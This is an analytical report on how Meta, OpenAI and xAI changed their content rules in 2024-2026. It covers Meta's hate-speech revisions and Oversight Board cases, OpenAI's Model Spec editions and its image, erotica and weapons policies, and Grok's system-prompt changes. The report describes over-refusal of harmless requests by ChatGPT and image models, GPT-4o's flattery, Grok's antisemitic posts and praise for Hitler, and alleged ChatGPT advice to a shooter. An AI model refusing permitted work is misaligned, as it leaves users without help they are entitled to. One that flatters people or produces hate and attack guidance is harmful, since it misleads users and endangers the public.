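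Meta kept many prohibitions for every protected group, including transgender people. Users still may not compare members of these groups to insects, wish them dead, call for their general exclusion from society or use slurs against them. Meta also still bans offers of services meant to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity.

Zuckerberg's reason concerns what people commonly say and doesn't address whether the statements are true or hurt anyone. A company that ties its rules to mainstream discourse will have to change them whenever opinion shifts and decide whose opinion counts. The American elections he mentioned are weak evidence of opinion elsewhere, and 95 per cent of Meta's users live outside the United States, according to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*.

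Meta doesn't apply this reason to every subject. Its director of content policy, Ben Good, said at a conference in April 2026 that the company removes Holocaust denial "not because it's false, which it is, but because it's antisemitic". Jewish Insider's *Meta defends content moderation policies* (2026) reports that Meta adopted this rule in October 2020 after four years of pressure from Jewish organisations. Good's explanation rests on a moral judgment that Meta treats as settled, even though the company reached it late.

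### Fewer automated removals

Zuckerberg also announced that Meta's classifiers, which had scanned posts for violations of any policy, would now look only for illegal content and severe violations. Kaplan said these included terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. Meta would act on less severe violations only after someone reported a post. It would also require much higher confidence before its software removed anything.

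If Meta requires more confidence before removing posts, it will wrongly remove fewer of them but miss more that break its rules. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate, and Meta raises the threshold for removal from 80 to 95 per cent. One in five posts scoring exactly 80 per cent doesn't break the rules, and Meta will now leave those up. But it will also leave up the other posts scoring between 80 and 95 per cent, most of which do break the rules. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful material.

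Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes in December 2024, when Meta was removing millions of items a day. The estimate covers all of Meta's policies, so it doesn't show how often the company wrongly removed posts about gender or immigration.

Software that removed too many posts also harmed the groups the old rules were meant to protect. EFF (2025), an American digital rights organisation, welcomed Meta's admission of error and pointed to reports that some mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. In one Oversight Board case, Meta had removed a drag artist's video over a slur that the performer used self-referentially, which the policy allowed. A supporter of the old rules could therefore welcome a higher threshold. The change to the classifiers corrected enforcement, and Meta could have made it without rewriting the policy.

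### Whether the old rules silenced ordinary opinion

People disagree about whether a transgender woman is a woman in every respect that matters to law and custom. A rule that punishes calling her a man makes one side of that argument use the other side's vocabulary. Similar rules constrain a believer who regards homosexuality as disordered, or a voter who thinks most migrants break the law. Millions of people hold such views and can vote on them, so a platform that removes these views is judging a live dispute while claiming only to keep the conversation civil. Free-speech groups largely took this position. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, praised Meta for loosening policies that restricted "important social speech", and FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, wrote that the changes closely matched its own recommendations.

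Parts of Meta's old text support the charge. Its list of "expressions of dismissal" included "I don't like", and its list of insults included "abnormal" and "I believe that males are superior to females". Many people find these opinions repugnant, but a rule that bans them covers far more than threats and dehumanisation.

The charge is weaker for bathrooms and sports, the subjects that critics of the old rules mention most often. The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) decision shows that Meta's unpublished guidance already let reviewers leave up calls to exclude people from sports on the basis of gender. Specialist teams could do the same for calls about bathrooms. Meta also told the Board that calling a transgender woman a man did not count as denying that transgender people exist. Much of what Meta announced in January was therefore already allowed, but users had no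 way of knowing that and might have held back posts that Meta would have left up.

Meta also still bans misgendering, under a rule against "claims about gender identity" in its bullying and harassment policy, which it did not revise in January. An adult who isn't a public figure can have such a post removed, but only by reporting it personally. This is closer to Twitter's original aim than anything X now enforces by choice, because it protects an identifiable person who objects and does not cover general statements such as Murphy's.

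### Whether the new text singles people out

The opposing argument starts from the principle that nobody should be degraded for belonging to a group, which people of many periods and political positions would endorse. Tolerating insults can also reduce speech, because people who are repeatedly insulted may leave a platform. Meta still accepts this in principle, and its policy opens with the statement that people speak more freely when they don't feel attacked for who they are. Critics complain that Meta then made exceptions for particular groups. GLAAD objected to the exemption for allegations of mental illness and to the word "transgenderism", which it says implies that being transgender is an ideology.

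Meta's exemption allows users to call gay men mentally ill because of their orientation, but the policy still prohibits calling Muslims mentally ill because of their faith. Meta justifies the exemption on the grounds that people argue about homosexuality in politics and religion. People argue about Islam too, and some atheists call all religious faith a delusion, but Meta created no matching exemption for insults to believers.

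Meta could have allowed the debate more evenly by using the distinction its policy already makes between attacking people and criticizing concepts. It could have let users argue that homosexuality is a sin or that doctors should treat gender dysphoria as an illness, while still banning them from saying that gay people are mentally ill. Meta may have doubted that reviewers could draw this line quickly in thousands of posts, but they have to draw it for religion, where criticism of a belief is just as hard to separate from contempt for its followers.

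Other criticisms don't match the policy's text. GLAAD lists a clause on slurs among the prohibitions that Meta removed, but Meta only deleted a sentence from the introduction and kept the ban itself in Tier 1. Tech Policy Press' *Meta’s Oversight Board Gives Hate a Pass* claims that the policy allows people to say that transgender people are prone to sexual violence. Tier 1 still prohibits calling a protected group sexual predators, although Meta leaves such posts up when they might refer to less than half of the group.

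The published text also doesn't fully describe what moderators do. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* explains that Meta supplements it with confidential guidelines, which staff received two days after the announcement. The Intercept (2025) obtained internal examples of a wide variety of comments that the new rules would permit. It quotes a scholar of content moderation at St. John's University who called it "a farce and a lie" to present the new rules as more neutral than the old ones. She saw the changes as political capture by the American right, to which Kaplan had long been Zuckerberg's liaison.

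The timing makes political pressure a plausible cause. In the same announcement, Zuckerberg promised to work with Trump against foreign censorship. He had told colleagues in 2021 that Facebook often regretted giving in to political pressure. But a company can align itself with a new government and also believe that its old rules went too far, as free-speech groups had argued before the election.

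### The Oversight Board's decisions

On 23 April 2025, the Oversight Board published its first rulings since Meta revised its rules in January, covering 11 cases. Where the old and new rules differed, the Board checked the posts against both and found that the revision affected none of the outcomes.

In one of the two gender identity cases, a woman filmed herself confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom, and the caption called the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The other post named a transgender athlete under 18 who had won a state-level race and called her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". A majority agreed with Meta that both posts could stay up, reasoning that they addressed matters of public debate and were unlikely to incite imminent violence. The majority added that removing prejudiced speech that falls short of incitement can drive speakers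 to platforms where they meet only people who agree with them.

The minority thought the captions presented all transgender identities as a delusion, which would have violated the old rule against denying a group's existence. It also rejected the majority's view that the athlete had voluntarily become a public figure by competing in a championship, a status that removed her protection against misgendering. It is hard to justify treating a child this way for the sake of debate, since people can argue about eligibility for women's races without naming her.

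The Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025) ruled against Meta for leaving up a German post that said the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta had left it up because it was unclear whether the author meant all, most or some migrants. The majority read it as a statement about migrants in general. It asked Meta to reverse its presumption in unclear cases, so that users would have to write "some" if they meant less than half of a group. The minority thought this would burden people discussing a legitimate election issue.

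The other migration post, from Poland's far-right Confederation alliance, used the word "murzyn" for a black man. Polish speakers widely regarded the word as neutral in the 20th century, and some still do. But the Polish Language Council called it archaic and pejorative in 2020, and the main dictionaries now mark it as offensive. In 2023 Meta considered adding it to its list of banned slurs but declined, partly because of its neutral history. Here Meta was slow to follow a shift towards stricter norms, the reverse of what Zuckerberg said had happened with gender and immigration.

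The Board criticised the January changes more sharply than it did Meta's handling of individual posts. It said Meta had announced them hastily and had not published any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. It asked the company to identify the risks to LGBTQ+ people and migrants and report on them every six months. It also asked Meta to remove "transgenderism" from the policy, saying that rules should use neutral language.

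In its June 2025 response to the *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) cases, Meta said it had assessed the risks before January, but it promised only to study whether the Board's recommendations were feasible. It defended the possible use of offensive terms as a way to explain clearly what the policy allows. On migration, Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024) records that the company agreed to consult outside groups about its slur lists and began reviewing "murzyn". Meta refused to reverse the presumption about half of a group. By March 2026 it was still "assessing feasibility" on "transgenderism", according to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning*, and the word remains in the policy. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

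### Evidence on the effects

Meta reported in May 2025 that mistaken removals in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. It said the prevalence of violating content had stayed about the same in most categories, with a small rise in bullying on Facebook. If the reported fall is in the number of mistakes rather than the error rate, part of it would result from Meta removing less content.

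Prevalence is a poor measure of the new policy's effects because Meta counts violations of whatever rules are in force. A post calling gay people mentally ill counted as a violation in December 2024 but not in February 2025. Such insults could have doubled without affecting the reported prevalence. A proper comparison would apply the same definition of a violation to random samples of posts from before and after the change.

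Outside groups report worse results. In April 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that Instagram had failed to remove 93 per cent of the extremist and hateful content reported to it, and linked this to Meta's looser rules. The figure measures Meta's response to reports, which matters more now that the company relies on them for lesser violations. It can't show a decline since January 2025 without results from the same test before that date. Its meaning also depends on whether the reported content broke Meta's rules or only the League's own standard. A GLAAD study cited by The Advocate found a rise in anti-LGBTQ+ content on Meta's platforms after the change, but GLAAD had campaigned against the new policy, so independent replication would strengthen the finding.

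In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fabricated video of a Scottish councillor appearing to say that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". The councillor and another person reported the video and then appealed, but no human at Meta reviewed the video, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. When the Board took up the case, Meta argued that the video referred only to some refugees. In September 2026 the Board's majority disagreed, as it had over the German post, and ordered Meta to remove the video. The minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views and deserved the stronger protection given to political speech.

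## OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT on controversial, offensive and adult material

OpenAI's rules govern what ChatGPT itself writes or draws, whereas Twitter's and Meta's governed what users could say to one another. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI loosened some of its rules and tightened others. It instructed ChatGPT to engage with controversial subjects, allowed more kinds of pictures and promised to allow erotica for adults. It also restricted what teenagers could ask about weapons and what ChatGPT would tell anyone about past mass attacks.

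### Controversial subjects in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec* on 8 May 2024. Under one of its defaults, ChatGPT was to describe the significant positions on a disputed subject, give the best reasoning for each, and make clear how much support each had. Another default was headed "Don't try to change anyone's mind".

The edition of 12 February 2025 ran to 63 pages, up from 10, according to ICAI's *OpenAI Updates Model Specifications Amid Shifts in Tech Policies*. OpenAI (2025) put the rules on controversial subjects under a new heading, "Seek the truth together". ChatGPT must not steer users towards an agenda of its own, and OpenAI counts refusing to discuss a controversial topic as steering, because silence "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". A guideline headed "No topic is off limits" bars ChatGPT from avoiding a subject solely because it is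 sensitive.

On some questions OpenAI asked for almost the same behaviour as before, although news reports presented the change as a large one. Both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the *Model Spec* include the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?", which concerns policies that favour members of disadvantaged groups, for example in university admissions. The 2024 edition gives two sample answers, and in both the assistant disclaims any opinion. In one, it then explains that supporters want to correct historical inequalities while critics see discrimination based on group identity, and asks for the user's view. In the other, it offers to present various perspectives and asks why the user wants to know. The 2025 edition contains two very similar answers and marks both as compliant.

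The 2025 edition adds an example in which a developer (a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models) tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model should then say that it opposes the policy, and a neutral answer would break the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the person asking may not know about the instruction. The 2024 draft already let developers override such defaults, so the example made an existing power explicit.

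The two editions differ more on persuasion. In a 2024 dialogue, a user insists the Earth is flat, and ChatGPT replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it is not there to persuade. In a 2025 dialogue, a user says taxes are bad and asks ChatGPT to change their mind. OpenAI now lists nearly the same reply as a violation and wants ChatGPT to argue for taxes. Part of the difference is that only the second user asked for an argument, but OpenAI had also moved from discouraging influence in general to permitting most persuasion on request.

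Critics had objected to the earlier default. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post with discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that "If information changes someone's mind, that is a feature." It also includes a proposal that models should separate factual claims from value judgments instead of just presenting both sides. A model could then correct a factual error plainly and answer a question about values by saying what follows if the user cares about a particular thing.

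OpenAI's 2025 text similarly separates factual questions from moral ones. On factual questions, ChatGPT should favour the position with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. However, it should plainly say that genocide and slavery are wrong, because OpenAI classes them as violations of fundamental human rights.

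To apply this rule, someone has to decide which moral disputes are over. Hardly anyone would now object to OpenAI's two examples, but legislators in several countries were still arguing about slavery in the middle of the 19th century. A company following the same rule in 1850 might have told its assistant to present both sides. Even when a company applies the rule in good faith, its judgments can reflect its era, because the views its staff consider significant depend on when and where they are writing.

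In one example in its 2024 draft, OpenAI recognised that a sentence can be a political slogan in one country and a platitude in another. If a user in the United States asks "Don't all lives matter?", ChatGPT should agree, but note that people who rejected the Black Lives Matter movement have used the phrase. If someone asks the equivalent question in Korean, without that context, it should simply agree.

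### What remained forbidden

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the post announcing the February edition, said that no idea was "inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model wasn't causing significant harm. The exceptions are in the Model Spec's "Stay in bounds" section. ChatGPT may never produce sexual content involving minors, even when translating a user's own text. It may not reveal private information about people or give detailed steps for harmful activities, though it may translate or summarise such material if the user supplies it. It also may not praise violent extremism or demean people for their race, religion, sexual orientation or disability.

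In some respects, the written rules became stricter between the two editions.

| Subject | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information | No instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats; information that is easy to find online generally allowed | No detailed steps for illicit or harmful activities, even for historical questions |
| Translating or analysing text that the user supplies | Never refuse | Comply, with limits |
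| Political persuasion | No specific rule | General arguments allowed; messages designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups banned |
| Sexual and graphic material | Nothing unsuitable for a professional conversation | No erotica or extreme gore outside suitable contexts |

Part of this tightening may come from OpenAI writing down restrictions that it was already training into its models. The 2024 draft said its list of rules was not exhaustive, whereas OpenAI intended the 2025 edition to cover every reason why its models should refuse a request.

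OpenAI also gave "No topic is off limits" the lowest level of authority in the document. Developers and users can override it without saying so, as when a recipe app's instructions imply that its chatbot shouldn't discuss sport. Most of the rules in "Stay in bounds" have the highest level, which no developer or user can override, so the restriction on dangerous instructions still applies when a question about a controversial subject asks for them.

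ChatGPT had also shown orange warnings on some conversations. *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Now Has Fewer Limits and More Freedom* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025) reported that OpenAI had removed them, citing Laurentia Romaniuk, whom the article described as an insider. Users had complained that the warnings often appeared on harmless conversations. OpenAI could remove them without changing ChatGPT's answers. Users might still have noticed this change more than the new document, because a warning can suggest that they have done something wrong even when they get a full answer.

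### Whether ChatGPT refused less often

Neither edition of the Model Spec is good evidence of how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI said in May 2024 that it had not yet used the draft in its current form, and in February 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the new edition. GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 also went against the Model Spec.

For its own test, OpenAI collected difficult prompts for each principle in the document, using model-generated text and expert review, and scored its models on how well they followed the principles. It reported a significant improvement over its best system of May 2024, which it attributed mostly to better training and possibly in part to changes in the rules.

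This test measures how closely a model follows the document, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT became more open. A model scores higher if it discusses the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, as the 2025 edition requires, and also if it refuses to explain how to build a bomb. Its score could therefore rise even if it refused more requests overall. OpenAI chose both the prompts and the standard, although it released the prompts so that others could run them.

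Independent fortnightly tests by Dai and colleagues, described in the first section, found that two successive models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both began declining more requests to repeat Wikipedia articles on abortion in late summer 2025. OpenAI had published "No topic is off limits" six months earlier, and its stated exceptions don't appear to forbid such requests.

These results show that a permissive written rule did not prevent refusals on political subjects. They can't show whether refusals fell after February 2025, because the test began that summer. Repeating an article is also an unusual request, and a model that declines it might still answer a question about abortion. To measure the effect of the new edition, researchers would need to ask models from before and after it the same ordinary questions, repeating each question several times.

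### The image policy of March 2025

In late March 2025 OpenAI added image generation by its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the policy for the feature in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

OpenAI created an opt-out list for public figures, so that anyone the model could depict could ask not to be depicted. Jang said the company didn't want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection. The list avoids that decision by leaving people to find out about it and opt out themselves. A president's staff can easily do this, but a local councillor may not learn of the list until a picture is already circulating.

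Jang gave two examples of requests that the previous model had refused for lack of clear guidelines, "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". She argued that these refusals had unintentionally implied that there was something offensive about those features. Gemini's reported refusals to draw white people had raised a similar problem a year earlier. Jang's argument works well for a user who wants a portrait to resemble a relative, but not for one who wants to mock a classmate with the same words, and the model often can't distinguish between them.

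Jang recognised the painful history of the swastika but wrote that a complete ban on hate symbols could prevent educational and cultural uses. OpenAI adopted this permissive principle while it was still developing technical methods to identify and refuse harmful uses. It chose stronger protections in decisions that affected people under 18.

Jang's general reason was that employees of AI laboratories "should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. She described asking whether staff were uncomfortable with an image because of their own opinions or because it could cause real-world harm. A company could use that question to catch some judgments that reflect the views of their time before they become rules, but it won't catch all of them because people also disagree about what counts as harm. For example, a swastika on a T-shirt might frighten people who see it without directly injuring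 anyone.

She also considered what people lose when ChatGPT refuses a request. A company can easily imagine the worst use of a new feature, but it never sees the jokes, gifts and lessons that people would have made without a restriction. She accepted that the policy would change again and wrote that the purpose of releasing products step by step was to make updates based on real-world feedback. In a blog post, the software developer Willison (2025) singled out the passage about employees as one that resonated. Neither post includes figures on how people used the new freedom.

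### Sexual content for adults

The 2024 Model Spec barred ChatGPT from producing anything that would be inappropriate "in a conversation in a professional setting", including erotica, slurs and extreme gore. This standard is a convention that depends on local agreement and could reasonably have been different. Offices discourage explicit sexual talk for good reasons, but many people use ChatGPT at home, where those reasons may not apply. A comment in the same draft said that OpenAI was exploring whether it could responsibly allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts".

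The February 2025 edition replaced the office standard with a rule against erotica and extreme gore, except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where it is appropriate. If a user asked for a story about two people having sex on a train, ChatGPT could decline or write a version without explicit detail. OpenAI said that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one, but that it would firmly oppose sexual deepfakes and revenge porn.

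Another dialogue in the 2025 edition suggests that OpenAI saw no moral objection to erotica as such. A user asks whether it is all right to read hardcore erotica with his wife, and ChatGPT should answer that it's perfectly fine. He then asks why ChatGPT won't help him write it. The approved answer says that OpenAI's policies currently forbid this and might change. OpenAI treats it as a violation if ChatGPT instead defends the ban by citing "strong reasons" for it.

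Protecting children, by contrast, is a durable commitment that people across many periods and political positions would still endorse as the basis for a rule. OpenAI bans sexual content involving minors, even in fiction or in text that the user supplies, though ChatGPT may discuss abuse in a factual, non-graphic way. OpenAI could allow erotica for adults without changing that ban.

The two issues are connected because OpenAI can't see who is typing. A story that is acceptable for an adult reader may be unsuitable for a 14-year-old, even if every character in it is an adult. According to Mediafax's *ChatGPT dezvoltă un sistem de verificare a vârstei*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a system in September 2025 that would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT. If unsure, it would treat them as under 18, and in some cases or countries OpenAI might ask for identity documents.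 Altman conceded that this would intrude on adults' privacy but considered the trade-off acceptable.

Altman described separate rules for adults and minors. ChatGPT would block explicit sexual content for minors and would not flirt with them, while adults could have flirtatious conversations if they wanted. It could help adults write fiction about suicide but would not discuss such fiction with teenagers. In October 2025 Altman promised erotica for verified adults in December.

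OpenAI did not introduce it in December. Instead, that month the company added rules for users aged 13 to 17, which, according to Fox News' *OpenAI tightens AI rules for teens but concerns remain*, ban immersive romantic roleplay and any sexual or violent roleplay, even if it isn't graphic. The limits apply even when a teenager describes the request as fictional, historical or educational. OpenAI was still working on separating adults from minors in October 2026, when it announced that it had strengthened its age prediction to move more suspected minors into the restricted version.

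If an age-estimation system requires stronger evidence that someone is an adult, it will let in fewer teenagers but shut out more adults. A company could therefore believe that adults should have access to erotica and still postpone it, so the missed date in December 2025 doesn't show that OpenAI had returned to the office standard of 2024.

### Weapons and past mass attacks

The February 2025 rules on violence depended heavily on what the user appeared to intend. If someone wanted help building a spherical bomb and asked for its volume, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse. If someone only asked for the volume of a spherical bomb of a given size, ChatGPT was supposed to calculate the answer, and OpenAI counted even asking about the user's intentions as a violation. OpenAI told the chatbot to assume good intentions when a request was ambiguous.

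This was still broadly OpenAI's position in April 2026. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI said it aimed to allow neutral questions about violence for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving operational detail out of the answers. It added that a message that seems harmless on its own may be part of a worrying pattern. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published on 14 May, announced updates designed to detect risk that emerges over time.

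On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it would restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers even when a question showed no sign of harmful intent, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT*. For users of all ages, it would limit detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with people who seemed to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI might temporarily pause their accounts after several such conversations. The company expected to start introducing the measures over the following weeks.

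Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* quotes OpenAI as saying it also restricts detailed comparisons of the scale of attacks "that could amplify an attacker's notoriety". The rule is based on a practical judgment that such detail can help or encourage imitators. It disadvantages historians, journalists and voters arguing about gun laws, for whom the weapon and how the attacker obtained it may be the central facts. Under the earlier approach, ChatGPT could generally have given them those facts without operational instructions, but someone planning an attack could also have obtained them by hiding his purpose.

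OpenAI had drawn criticism that year over two shootings. Families of victims of a shooting at Florida State University sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on weapons, timing and ways to maximise casualties. OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026), the source for this account, is an automated summary of the families' allegations, which are not court findings. Engadget also reports that Altman publicly apologised because OpenAI had not alerted police to alarming chat logs connected with a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

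Neither news report quotes OpenAI saying that these cases prompted the October rules, but the overlap in subject matter makes a connection likely. The lawsuit concerns advice on weapons and publicity, and the new rules address both. The measures for ending conversations and pausing accounts respond to the kind of warning signs at issue in Tumbler Ridge, though neither measure would by itself alert the police.

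Companies do not always loosen content rules as they grow more comfortable with a technology. OpenAI tightened its rules for teenagers in 2025. The October 2026 restrictions on information about past attacks are a clearer example because they apply to adults and cover information that has ordinary historical uses. They also narrow OpenAI's 2025 promise about controversial subjects, since users may still discuss a massacre with ChatGPT but can no longer get some of the information it could previously provide.

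### Why OpenAI changed its rules

OpenAI mostly explains the looser rules as a matter of principle. It has argued that if it trained models to judge instructions by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The dates partly support this explanation, since the 2024 draft already told ChatGPT to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion and raised the possibility of sexual content for adults. But the company does adjudicate morality when it decides that slavery is a closed question and euthanasia an open one, and a general belief in freedom can't explain why it loosened the rules when it did.

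Some users wanted looser rules. OpenAI cited requests for a grown-up mode, and Urdiales Antelo describes complaints on the company's developer forum that ChatGPT avoided celebrity deaths, natural disasters and violence in fiction. OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It said their responses directly informed some changes, but admitted that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The forum complaints may not be representative either, because users who were content with the old rules had little reason to post.

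Commentators also pointed to competition. The Decoder noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, placed fewer restrictions on images, and Urdiales Antelo mentioned xAI's chatbot Grok and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither cites a decision OpenAI made because of a rival. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec offers better evidence. In it, OpenAI says it trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". The company presumably knew that the same reasoning applied to ChatGPT.

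ICAI linked the February 2025 edition to the Trump administration, which had taken office 23 days earlier, but gave no evidence beyond the timing. Some of the new examples do seem to address conservative complaints. In one, ChatGPT should reply "Yes" when asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war. In another, a user asks whether it's all right to celebrate Independence Day, and ChatGPT should say so without lecturing about the nation's failings. These examples may show that OpenAI considered politics when choosing what to illustrate, but they are weak evidence that the administration caused the policy, much of which the company had published six months before the election. OpenAI's announcement also contains nothing like Zuckerberg's statement that the elections were a cultural tipping point.

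Lawsuits best explain the stricter rules. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. A week later the company promised stronger protections for teenagers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports the family's claim that OpenAI had "intentionally" weakened its safeguards on self-harm before his death. If a court accepts that claim, the case will show that loosening a rule can do serious harm. Attorneys general from 42 states added to the legal pressure by urging technology companies to protect children better.

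OpenAI states this motive openly. The February edition and the 27 October edition of OpenAI (2025) both list protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among their goals. The concern for users can still be sincere, since a death can both distress a company's staff and expose the company to damages.

Lawsuits tend to push the rules to be stricter, while complaints from users tend to push them to be looser. A family can sue when ChatGPT gives a dangerous answer, but a student who can't find out how an attacker obtained his gun has no comparable claim and may look elsewhere. Users notice unnecessary refusals far more often than they encounter a catastrophe. This may be why OpenAI loosened its rules on political argument and pictures, where users mostly complained that ChatGPT refused too much, and tightened them on teenagers and violence, where the complaints came from bereaved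 families.

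## Rules against political correctness: Grok's instructions and the US federal order

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US government each adopted a rule to correct what they saw as political bias in chatbots. xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. xAI removed its instruction within about ten days, but the federal order was still in force in mid-November 2026.

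### Grok's instruction

Grok replies to X users who tag it in a post. Musk had accused it of "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". According to PolitiFact, xAI changed Grok's system prompt that weekend. The new prompt instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, dates the change to Monday 7 July and adds that the prompt required the politically incorrect claims to be substantiated.

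Outsiders could read the new lines because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts in May. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI did so after an edit it called "unauthorized" made Grok post about "white genocide" in South Africa.

On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off on X that afternoon. It also deleted the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use. But The Decoder found a similar permission in the prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released the same week. xAI then seems to have removed that one too, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses*. The instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased stayed in Grok 4's prompt.

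Both sentences contained contested judgments. The surviving one sets Grok's conclusion about a source before Grok has read it. The deleted one was based on the assumption that chatbots were leaving out true claims because they offended people. But an instruction to state well-substantiated claims would have covered the offensive ones too. Mentioning political incorrectness singles out claims that offend particular people, and so encourages the model to favour those claims. Which claims count as politically incorrect also depends on the time and place. In the United States of the 1950s, a defence of interracial marriage would have offended more people than an attack on it.

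### xAI's account of the cause

xAI did not blame the published sentence. In a statement on 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* describes, the company apologised and attributed the posts to an update that had introduced "deprecated code", meaning old code that it no longer intended to use. By xAI's account, the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours. It added an obsolete set of instructions to the ones Grok was supposed to follow. The company said the underlying language model was not at fault.

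xAI said it had run experiments to find out which of the obsolete instructions caused the posts, and had identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together they led Grok to match whatever a user had already written, including hate speech.

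Under this explanation, the published sentence that xAI had just added on purpose was not at fault. The idea behind it could still have been, because one of the three instructions xAI blamed expresses nearly the same attitude.

### What one sentence can do

An edit to a system prompt reaches all users at once. A phrase in the prompt can also affect answers on subjects its author never considered, because the model generates each word based on all the text before it. For example, people online often use "politically incorrect" to introduce a joke or a claim about an ethnic group, and a model trained on their writing may learn that association along with the literal meaning.

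The requirement that claims be substantiated may have restrained Grok less than a human reader would expect. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the word "if" did little to restrain DALL·E 3, but nobody has published a similar comparison for Grok.

The New York Times measured the combined effect of xAI's changes by putting the same political questions to Grok under different prompts. According to The Decoder, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A few lines of text could shift many answers, but they didn't override everything the model had learned in training. Because xAI changed several lines, the test can't isolate the effect of the sentence about political incorrectness.

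The timing partly supports xAI's account. If the published sentence had been enough to produce praise for Hitler, the posts could have started as soon as xAI added it, but they became a scandal only after the obsolete instructions went live. However, both texts were active on 8 July, and each may have strengthened the other's effect. To separate their effects, xAI would have to run the same model on the same threads with neither text, with each alone and with both. The company described experiments on the obsolete instructions but published no figures, and it had a reason to prefer an explanation based on old code. Its deletion of the published sentence isn't evidence either way, since a company would want to remove such a line after a scandal even if it had no effect.

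Later problems with Grok 4 had other causes. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. One user who asked about immigration policy saw in the model's reasoning that it was searching for Musk's views, although the published prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI responded by adding an instruction that answers must come from Grok's own analysis.

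### The order's two principles

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, fifteen days after Grok's antisemitic posts. The order requires agency heads to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The order's first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

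That exception makes the order milder than its title, because a company can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing its judgments, for example in a published system prompt or specification. xAI's instruction about media bias might qualify, since xAI had published it.

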